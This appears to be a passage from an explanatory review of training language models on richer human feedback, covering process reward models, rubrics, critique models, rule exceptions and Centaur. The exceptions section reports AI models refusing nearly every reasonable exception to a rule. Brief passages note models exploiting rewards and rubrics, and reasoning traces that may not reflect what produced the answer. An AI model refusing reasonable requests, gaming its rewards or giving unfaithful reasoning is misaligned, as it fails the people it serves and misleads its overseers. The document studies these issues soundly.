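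Continuation labels also change the meaning of a step's score, which becomes an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. If that chance is 50% at every step of a five-step solution, the whole solution has a 50% chance of being right, but multiplying the five scores gives about 3%. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for reward models trained on continuation labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

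The labels from the model judge and from the continuations cover the same 860,000 samples, so the difference between 46.5 and 40.1 comes from the labels. The comparison with human labels is less closely matched, because people labelled different solutions, which were written by another model and chosen because they were convincing. PRM800K's raters also stopped at the first error, which is what a model has to find in ProcessBench. These advantages may explain some of the human labels' lead. However, the human-labelled problems all came from MATH, and the lead held on harder olympiad problems.

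Zhang and colleagues combined the automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the model judge and the continuations placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples survived, and a reward model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model, built with this filter, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. A large, filtered set of automatic labels can therefore produce a better reward model than a smaller set of human ones, although the improvement was measured against experts' marks in ProcessBench.

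### Correct steps and human steps

All of these experiments measure correctness, nearly always in mathematics, and none tests whether a model reasons as a person does. The disease question has at least two sound solutions. One uses counts out of 1,000 people, and the other applies Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Most people would probably find the counts easier to follow, but a rater who marks steps only as correct or incorrect would give both solutions full marks. A model could therefore get perfect step labels for reasoning that few people would come up with.

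Lightman and colleagues argue that step feedback should make reasoning easier to interpret because it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans". This is plausible, since raters have to understand a step before they can approve it, but the experiment didn't measure interpretability. It used reward models only to select solutions and measured how often the selected answers were right. Uesato and colleagues came closer to measuring interpretability by having people judge the steps of trained models, but those people checked only for mistakes. Uesato and colleagues also point out that a written trace doesn't necessarily represent the computation that produced the answer, with either kind of feedback.

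### Where step labels remain in use

By 2026, automatic checks had replaced much of the human judgement used to train models to reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from people judging each output to checks that a developer can reuse on any number of outputs. These checks work best in mathematics and programming, where people still have some influence because someone has to supply the answers or write the tests.

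*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for process reward models by pointing to a weakness of answer checks on hard problems. In a common training method, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution's reward counts only relative to the group's average. If every solution is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A process reward model can still give different rewards to a solution that fails at step 2 and one that fails at step 9.

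Gan and colleagues train theirs partly on human labels, using a random 20% of PRM800K together with three times as many solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. Those human labels end at the first error, but today's models often go back and correct themselves. Gan and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and that it repairs reasoning that had gone wrong. If v is the probability that the reasoning is currently sound, each step updates it as follows:

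new v = v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair

Suppose v is 0.95 after step 2 of the disease solution. Step 3 has a break probability of 0.6 and repairs nothing, so v falls to 0.38. Step 4 drops the mistaken reasoning and counts the healthy people who test positive. It has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, so v rises to about 0.80. Under multiplication, the score could never have recovered. However, a high final score no longer means every step was right, and this solution would still count as flawed by the standard of Uesato and colleagues.

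Gan and colleagues report that their model improves on the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter reward model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their model is smaller but builds on a newer Qwen model, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the human labels. Still, labels that people wrote for GPT-4's solutions in 2023 remain useful as a small, careful supplement to easy answer checks.

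Many tasks have no single correct answer to check against. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks in which a model acts on a computer, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context. For these tasks, developers rely on learned reward models, rubrics (lists of written criteria) and language models as judges, all of which a model can learn to exploit.

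## Training experiments with marked passages, written comments and rubrics

A rater comparing two answers to an open-ended task often has to weigh several faults. One answer may be accurate but rambling, and the other well organised but wrong about a date. The rater's choice doesn't record which fault decided it. To record more of the rater's judgement, researchers have asked people to mark faulty passages, write comments, or list what a good answer should contain.

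### Marking passages by type of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested marked passages on factual questions that need answers several sentences long. Each question came with Wikipedia excerpts to draw on. The researchers first trained T5-large, an older language model, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in its answers to about 2,850 other questions.

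| Type of error | Unit of text | How often two workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers highlighted the words that were wrong, but two workers seldom highlighted exactly the same ones. They agreed much more often on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained an error, so Wu and colleagues used these larger units for training. Unlike kappa, the percentages in the table include agreement by chance.

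The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first two models give +1 to each unit of text that seems free of the error and −1 to each that seems to contain it. The third scores the whole answer for completeness. During training, the researchers multiplied the three rewards by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, and applied each at the end of the text it scored.

In one of their examples, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so it earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A single score for the whole text couldn't distinguish between the two sentences. But with 0.3 for completeness, the total reward is 0.9, even though the model got the question wrong.

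For comparison, the same workers ranked answers by overall quality. Marking and correcting one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers to the same question, and both jobs paid about $1.65 per question. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

Workers then judged answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on marked passages made fewer errors of each type than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, it won 61 comparisons (30.5%) and lost 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage is therefore clearer for the errors that workers had marked than for overall quality.

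One reason for the advantage may be that specific errors are easier to predict. The completeness reward model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference reward model and 50% for random guessing.

A second experiment varied only how much text each score covered. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity scorer instead of human raters. The scorer rated either the whole text or each sentence as GPT-2 finished it. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs per prompt fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores. Both versions used the same scorer, so the extra improvement came from locating the toxic sentence.

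Marking separate errors doesn't show how much each one matters, so the developer has to choose the weights. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages. An overall preference at least includes the rater's own view of such trade-offs.

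### How a written comment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a written comment doesn't supply one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used comments to produce better examples for a model to imitate. They worked with summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site:

1. A model summarised a post.
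2. A person described the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model read the comment and wrote five revisions.
4. The same model estimated how well each revision dealt with the comment, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.
5. GPT-3 learned to write the chosen revision when given only the original post.

The last step doesn't include the comment, so GPT-3 learns from it only to the extent that the revision reflects it. Human evaluators found that the chosen revisions addressed the comment's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model revised its summary without seeing the comment.

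The check in step 4 was also weak. Evaluators preferred the revision it chose over a random one in 56% of cases, but choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%.

Scheurer and colleagues collected comments on 5,000 summaries. They trained one model on revisions based on those comments and another on human-written summaries, then compared each model's summaries with ones that people had written. The first model won 31.3% of its comparisons and the second won 28.9%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the two methods may be equally good.

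Ordinary comparisons worked better than comments alone. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries and used it to pick the best of 64. The chosen summaries beat those from every model trained by imitation alone, though writing 64 summaries for every post takes far more computation. When the same reward model chose from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, its picks matched human summaries and were preferred to them 50.8% of the time, so the models seem to have learned different things from comments and comparisons.

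Another approach is to leave the comment in the model's input during training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this preserves the most information, but warns that a model may learn to follow comments even when they are wrong. For example, if a rater who neglects base rates says the answer to the disease question should be 95%, a model trained to accept every correction would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

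### Comments on reasoning, and who writes them

A comment can be especially useful when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a puzzle where a model must find a path across a grid with obstacles. In one attempt, the model claimed that no path existed. It then received a critique showing that it could move down to a particular square, and it found a path on its second attempt.

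Without critiques, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. It learned little because its answers all received the same reward, as happens when every solution in a group is wrong. The critique showed it a move it hadn't considered. By the end of training, its reasoning had also improved on first attempts, before it received any critique.

This result doesn't show that people's comments would teach a model to reason as they do. A program can check whether a square is free, so a useful critique in this puzzle needs no human judgement. Scheurer and colleagues used comments from people, but on summaries, which had no reasoning trace to correct. They also describe later work by Bai and colleagues, who avoided the cost of collecting comments from people by training a chat assistant on comments written by a language model. Those comments reflect human judgement only as far as the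 model that wrote them has learned it.

### Critiques that help raters find flaws

A model can also write comments for the rater, who decides whether to accept them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model and could use or edit them.

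People had written some of the summaries to mislead, and had recorded the flaw hidden in each. Raters with critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. Both groups took about the same time, apart from the extra minutes that raters with critiques spent writing up more flaws.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They judged a similar share valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. But assisted raters made more criticisms overall, so valid ones rose from an average of 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

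In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. The inserted bugs made the ranking easier, because contractors already knew what a good critique should point out.

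CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues caution that these contractors don't represent the best human reviewers. The contractors wrote shorter reviews than the model did and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

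CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and criticized trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without it.

Starting from a model's critique risks the same anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues found when crowdworkers labelled themes. Here, the contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they weren't accepting everything. But they added their own comments less often, so they could easily miss a flaw that CriticGPT had missed.

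Critiques can also uncover errors in existing training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors then reviewed again the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Some of this gap may arise because CriticGPT selected worse answers for review, which would itself help find bad labels.

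McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved feedback. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that critics may introduce consistent biases. If a critic always flags the same harmless habit, many raters may start to penalise it, and the model will learn to avoid it.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Comments apply to one output, but a rubric can be used on every answer to the same question. Suppose a patient has tested positive for the disease in the earlier example and asks what to do. An expert could write three criteria:

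- The answer recommends a follow-up test: 5 points.
- It explains that most positive results are false alarms because the disease is rare: 3 points.
- It tells the patient that the chance of having the disease is 95%: −4 points.

An answer that recommends another test but also gives the 95% figure meets the first and third criteria, so it scores 5 − 4 = 1 point. The maximum is 8, because a perfect answer would earn both positive scores and avoid the penalty. This answer therefore gets 1/8, or 12.5%. Without the false claim, it would get 5/8, or 62.5%.

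HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics written by clinicians to grade answers in 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets, so the score depends on both the clinicians' choice of criteria and how the model applies them. Two physicians could agree that an answer should mention a risk but disagree about whether a vague warning is enough.

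### Using rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the Qwen model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The researchers sorted criteria into four categories and, in one version, gave them fixed weights: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

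One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: full 780 | Answer B: about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
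| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes how severe the problem is | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
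| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The two answers are invented to show how the weights work. Answer A recommends more than five times the right dose, yet its reward is only 0.11 lower than that of Answer B, which gives the safe dose and explains it. A doctor might have a rule that any dangerous dose makes an answer unacceptable, whatever else it contains. A weighted sum can't express that rule unless the weight on safety is greater than all the others combined. The points systems for kidney allocation had the same problem representing the judgements of people who used thresholds.

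Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to GPT-4o-mini and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weights, perhaps because the judge could treat a serious mistake as decisive. But it is harder to see why an answer received its score.

With this method, the trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than one trained on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. The HealthBench gain may come partly from how the test was graded, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the results. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is more convincing.

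A further experiment compared rubrics from different sources. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, using the human-written rubrics for the test:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
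| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as human-written ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, since the model-written rubrics scored almost 4 points lower without it. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat a judge given a reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points.

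Neither weights nor pitfalls seemed to matter much. In a related test, removing the pitfalls from a full rubric left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because this requires predicting which mistakes another model will make. People with experience in the field may be better at it, but the experiment didn't test human-written pitfalls separately.

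### Rubrics for the reasoning itself

Most criteria in these medical rubrics concern what an answer contains, but a rubric can also cover how a model reaches it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work on mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports a study in which combining automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

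*MoReBench* (2025) applies this approach to moral reasoning, evaluating the procedure as well as the outcome. In the kidney cases, a rubric could score whether a model considers how long each patient has waited and notices that one has young children. Two answers recommending different patients could both score well. Such a rubric comes closer to measuring cognitive alignment than a count of how often the model picks the same patient as people do.

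However, a model could earn these points by mentioning every consideration without using any of them to make its choice. Altered test cases, like those for checking people's own explanations, could show whether waiting time affects the model's choice. Experts would also have to agree on which considerations belong in the rubric, and a fixed list may penalise a good argument that none of them thought of.

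### Cost and gain

Richer feedback may work better simply because people spent more time on it. Few of these experiments rule that out.

| Comparison | What was equal | What differed or wasn't measured |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages and preferences (Wu and colleagues) | Workers, and about six minutes per question | Workers marked one answer but compared four |
| Sentence and whole-text toxicity scores (Wu and colleagues) | The automatic scorer | Sentence scores needed more computation |
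| Comments and comparisons (Scheurer and colleagues) | Annotators and posts | Time for each task; computation when choosing among 64 summaries |
| Raters with and without critiques (Saunders and colleagues) | Roughly, time per summary | The cost of training the critic; the effect on a trained model |
| Human-written and model-written rubrics (Gunjal and colleagues) | Training questions | The cost of writing the rubrics and reference answers |

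Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that more detailed human feedback can be worth collecting, because their comparison matched both the questions and the workers' time. Their method reduced specific errors without taking more of the workers' time, but it didn't clearly improve overall quality. It also required extra work from developers, who had to define the error types and find units workers could agree on before labelling began.

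Scheurer and colleagues spent about $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation, which included comments, comparisons and human-written summaries. That total doesn't show whether the same money would have been better spent on comparisons alone.

Developers can reuse a rubric, so the work of writing it is spread over many answers. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, scored 16 answers to each question at a time. But each of their rubrics was specific to one question, and a generic rubric for all questions worked less well. A new question therefore needs a new rubric, while a reward model trained on marked passages can score answers to questions that no rater has seen. None of these experiments compared an hour spent writing rubrics with an hour spent marking passages.

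## Training experiments that aim at human-like decisions

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained models to give correct or improved answers. They can also train a model to decide as people do, even when people are wrong. A model trained this way should often answer 95% to the disease question. Such experiments can test whether a model learns more from people's reasons than from their verdicts alone.

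### When following the rule is unreasonable

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) studies cases where someone has a rule to follow and a good reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. In another, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived.

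There were ten such scenarios with six versions each, 60 cases in all. The price of the flour, for example, ranged from $10.01 to $25 across the versions. In December 2024, 303 crowdworkers in the United States each answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each case. They answered yes or no and then explained why.

People often made exceptions. Most (92.3%) bought the flour at $10.01, and 72.7% accepted the torn shirt. They also considered how far a case departed from the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 59.6% approved an order from 10.01 miles away, but 90.6% refused one from 25 miles away.

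The researchers gave the same cases to 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models refused almost every exception. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases, and Google's models, the most flexible, did so in 48. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

DiSorbo and colleagues compared a model with people by taking the difference between the model's refusal rate and people's in each case, then averaging these differences. When the flour cost $10.01, 7.7% of people refused to buy it, so a model that always refuses differs from people by 92.3 percentage points in that case.

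The researchers first tried to close the gap with prompts. Some prompts told the model to apply consequentialism, which judges an act by its outcomes; deontology, which judges it by duties; or virtue ethics, which judges it by character. The models still refused far more often than people. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under consequentialism because the friend might be upset. It cited a duty to follow instructions under deontology and integrity under virtue ethics. The decision stayed the same while the reasons changed, so the reasons probably had little influence on it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, reducing the average gap for GPT-4o-mini from 45.3 points to 40.6.

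### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that is, trained them further on a small set of examples. They made a separate copy of the model for each scenario. Some copies learned from people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others learned from the answer followed by the person's explanation, about 18 words in total.

OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, apparently because some examples seemed to break its usage policies. The researchers therefore used only the first 50 explanations per scenario for GPT-4o and could train it on only some scenarios.

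| Training | GPT-4o: average gap from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap from people |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 points (303 answers, four scenarios) | 16.2 points (303 answers, ten scenarios) |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 points (50 explanations, five scenarios) | 21.9 points (303 explanations, ten scenarios) |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

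For GPT-4o, 50 explanations closed much more of the gap than 303 bare answers. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the flour scenario appears only in the set with explanations. The 50 explanations also total about 900 words, so the model had more text to learn from, though from fewer people.

The comparison for Gemini is cleaner, since both versions learned from the same 303 people on the same ten scenarios. The model trained on bare answers did slightly better, differing significantly from people in 20 of the 60 cases, compared with 32 for the model trained on explanations. Only the GPT-4o results fit the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations are "critical" for alignment. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that more bare answers can make up for the missing explanations. But GPT-4o also had 303 answers per scenario and learned much less from them, so the number of answers can't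 fully explain the Gemini result.

The training examples put the yes or no before the explanation. A model that learns this format gives its verdict before it writes any reason, so the written reason can't have guided the verdict. If explanations help, they do so by changing the model during training. After fine-tuning, the models' explanations closely resembled people's in a numerical comparison of their content, but this doesn't show that the models decided for those reasons.

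Part of the improvement may come from randomness. The researchers ran most of the original models with randomness switched off, but ran the fine-tuned ones at the default setting. If 60% of people refuse a request, a model that always refuses it is off by 40 percentage points, while one that refuses at random 60% of the time matches the human rate exactly without judging the case any better. With randomness off, the fine-tuned models usually gave the same verdict each time they saw a given case. They still made more exceptions overall than the original models, so randomness doesn't explain the whole change.

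### Whether the training carries over to new cases

The researchers also tested each explanation-trained model on the nine scenarios it hadn't seen. A model trained on the flour scenario, for example, had to decide about loans and airline tickets. The trained GPT-4o models had an average gap of 23.6 points, larger than on familiar scenarios but much smaller than the original model's 42.6.

The models could have achieved this simply by refusing less often. To check, DiSorbo and colleagues compared the models' refusal rates with people's after shuffling the six versions in every possible order. The true order gave a closer match than the shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the models had learned to respond to how serious each exception was. Researchers use altered test cases in a similar way to check people's explanations.

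Gemini's result is odd because its gap was smaller on new scenarios (15.8 points) than on the ones it had trained on (21.9). Averaging may explain this. In the shuffling test, the researchers averaged the refusal rates of several fine-tuned models before comparing them with people's. If they calculated the 15.8 the same way, one model's excess refusals could have cancelled out another's excess approvals.

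DiSorbo and colleagues write that Gemini also transferred what it learned when trained on answers alone, but they give transfer figures only for models trained on explanations. Their reported results therefore don't show whether training on explanations transfers to new situations better than training on answers alone.

It also measures only behavioural similarity. Nobody asked the crowdworkers to reconsider their answers, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might follow the rules more closely. A bank may have good reasons not to want a loan officer, human or AI, who makes exceptions as readily as the average crowdworker.

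### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human choices at a much larger scale. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, including memory tests, gambling games and planning tasks, into plain text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on it to create the Centaur model. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

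During training, Centaur processed the whole transcript of a session, but the training signal came only from the participant's responses. So it learned to predict what a person would do next, given the instructions and everything that person had done so far.

The researchers scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. An average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%. The table gives this probability in brackets. The specialised models in the last column are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of behaviour.

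| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | Not tested |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues had set aside 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other tests differed more from the training data. One kept the same task but replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets. The gambling game had three options, while Centaur had been trained on similar games with two. The logic problems differed most, because the researchers had deliberately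 left all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the model is given the person's earlier choices before each prediction. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur in three experiments where it had to continue from its own earlier choices. In one of these experiments, some people tend to repeat choices that were just rewarded, while others plan ahead using what they know about how the game works. Centaur produced both patterns and mixtures of the two, as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur as a substitute for human participants and concluded that it predicts people well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from theirs.

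A later result supports the claim that Centaur's training carries over to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a larger successor to Psych-101 to test Centaur on tasks outside its training set. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the same model before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). The true average could plausibly lie between about 0.08 and 0.48. In the same study, the usual kinds of post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses.

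### Does predicting choices show a human-like process?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Several groups of researchers object that accurate predictions don't show that it is one. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They add that Centaur's creators made a more modest claim in *Nature* than in their first version of the paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that a model that reproduces people's behaviour doesn't necessarily share their cognitive mechanisms. It recommends examining what a fine-tuned model has seen in training before drawing conclusions from its performance.

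According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur helps predict how long people take to respond, which doesn't necessarily contradict this finding. They estimated people's response times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, and did not claim that Centaur itself takes as long as a person.

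Others suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had matched people best, and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial and the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with a command to answer "J" every time.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

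In the first two conditions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

The condition with only choices is strong evidence that such patterns explain part of Centaur's success, because that text contains nothing about the task. The other two are harder to interpret. Without instructions, the transcript still describes each trial and the points it earned, so a reader could often work out the task. The command to answer "J" conflicts with the transcript, where the participant keeps choosing other answers. Centaur was trained to predict the participant, and a person with the same job might ignore the command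 too. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use some of the information in the text.

Centaur's creators don't appear to have published a direct reply to Liu and Ding's findings. Live Science contacted them about the findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the test doesn't refute the wider research programme but shifts the burden of proof.

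The 2026 result on new tasks is the closest thing to an answer. If Centaur had only memorised peculiarities of its training experiments, it shouldn't have improved on different ones. But some shortcuts, such as expecting people to repeat their last answer, would work in many experiments, so the result is stronger evidence against memorisation than against shortcuts.

A model can be useful to psychologists even if it doesn't think as people do. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice using 50 experiments in which the model Centaur stood in for human participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can carry over from Centaur to people. A theory that passes this test predicts people's choices but could still be wrong about how people make them.

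### Training a model to explain people's choices

Centaur predicts choices without giving reasons. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to get both predictions and reasons from one model. They used more than 14,000 choices between gambles. In one, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. The average payout of B is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70, but some people still prefer the certain $27.

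The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to act as a psychological theorist, reason step by step and then estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, it earned 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. It could earn up to 0.5 more for giving the prediction in the right format and after the reasoning. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so this was outcome feedback, with people's choices in place of a correct answer.

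After training, the model's typical error (the root mean square) on new gambles was about 12 percentage points, down from 26. Fine-tuning the same model to give predictions without reasoning worked equally well, so the reasoning didn't make the predictions more accurate. The researchers could read the reasoning, though, and most of it concerned average payouts and people's dislike of risk.

As one of several checks on the explanations, Zhu and colleagues showed 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, ten gambles each. Each gamble came with the model's reasoning from before and after training, with the final predictions hidden. The volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5% of cases, modestly but significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

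The researchers also swapped the reasoning between the two versions of the model:

| Model making the prediction | With its own reasoning | With the other version's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 points | 15 points |
| After training | 12 points | 26 points |

The text affects the prediction, which is a basic requirement for faithfulness. But the researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end, and they found that the reasoning itself often included a final estimate. The swap may therefore have passed on the answer along with the argument for it.

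Zhu and colleagues also replaced people's choices with artificial ones, and the model's explanations changed with the data. When the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher average payout, the model's reasoning shifted towards calculating averages. When they preferred whichever gamble had fewer possible outcomes, complexity came up more often in its reasoning. In both cases, its reasoning still included ideas that were not needed to explain the artificial choices, such as dislike of risk. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt still described the task as explaining human choices.

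None of these checks compared the explanations with how the participants had reasoned, which would need think-aloud recordings or interviews like those in earlier sections. The model also predicted percentages for a whole group, and a group that splits 71 to 29 may contain people using several rules. It seems premature to infer from the traces, as Zhu and colleagues do, that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. A model may mention average payouts often because they are easy to calculate and common in its training text.

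Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of training mostly draws out theories the model already knows. It would probably not have discovered prospect theory, an influential account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, if nobody had written about it. The method also depends on the original model's ability. With a smaller model, which failed to calculate average payouts, the typical error after reinforcement learning was about 23 points.

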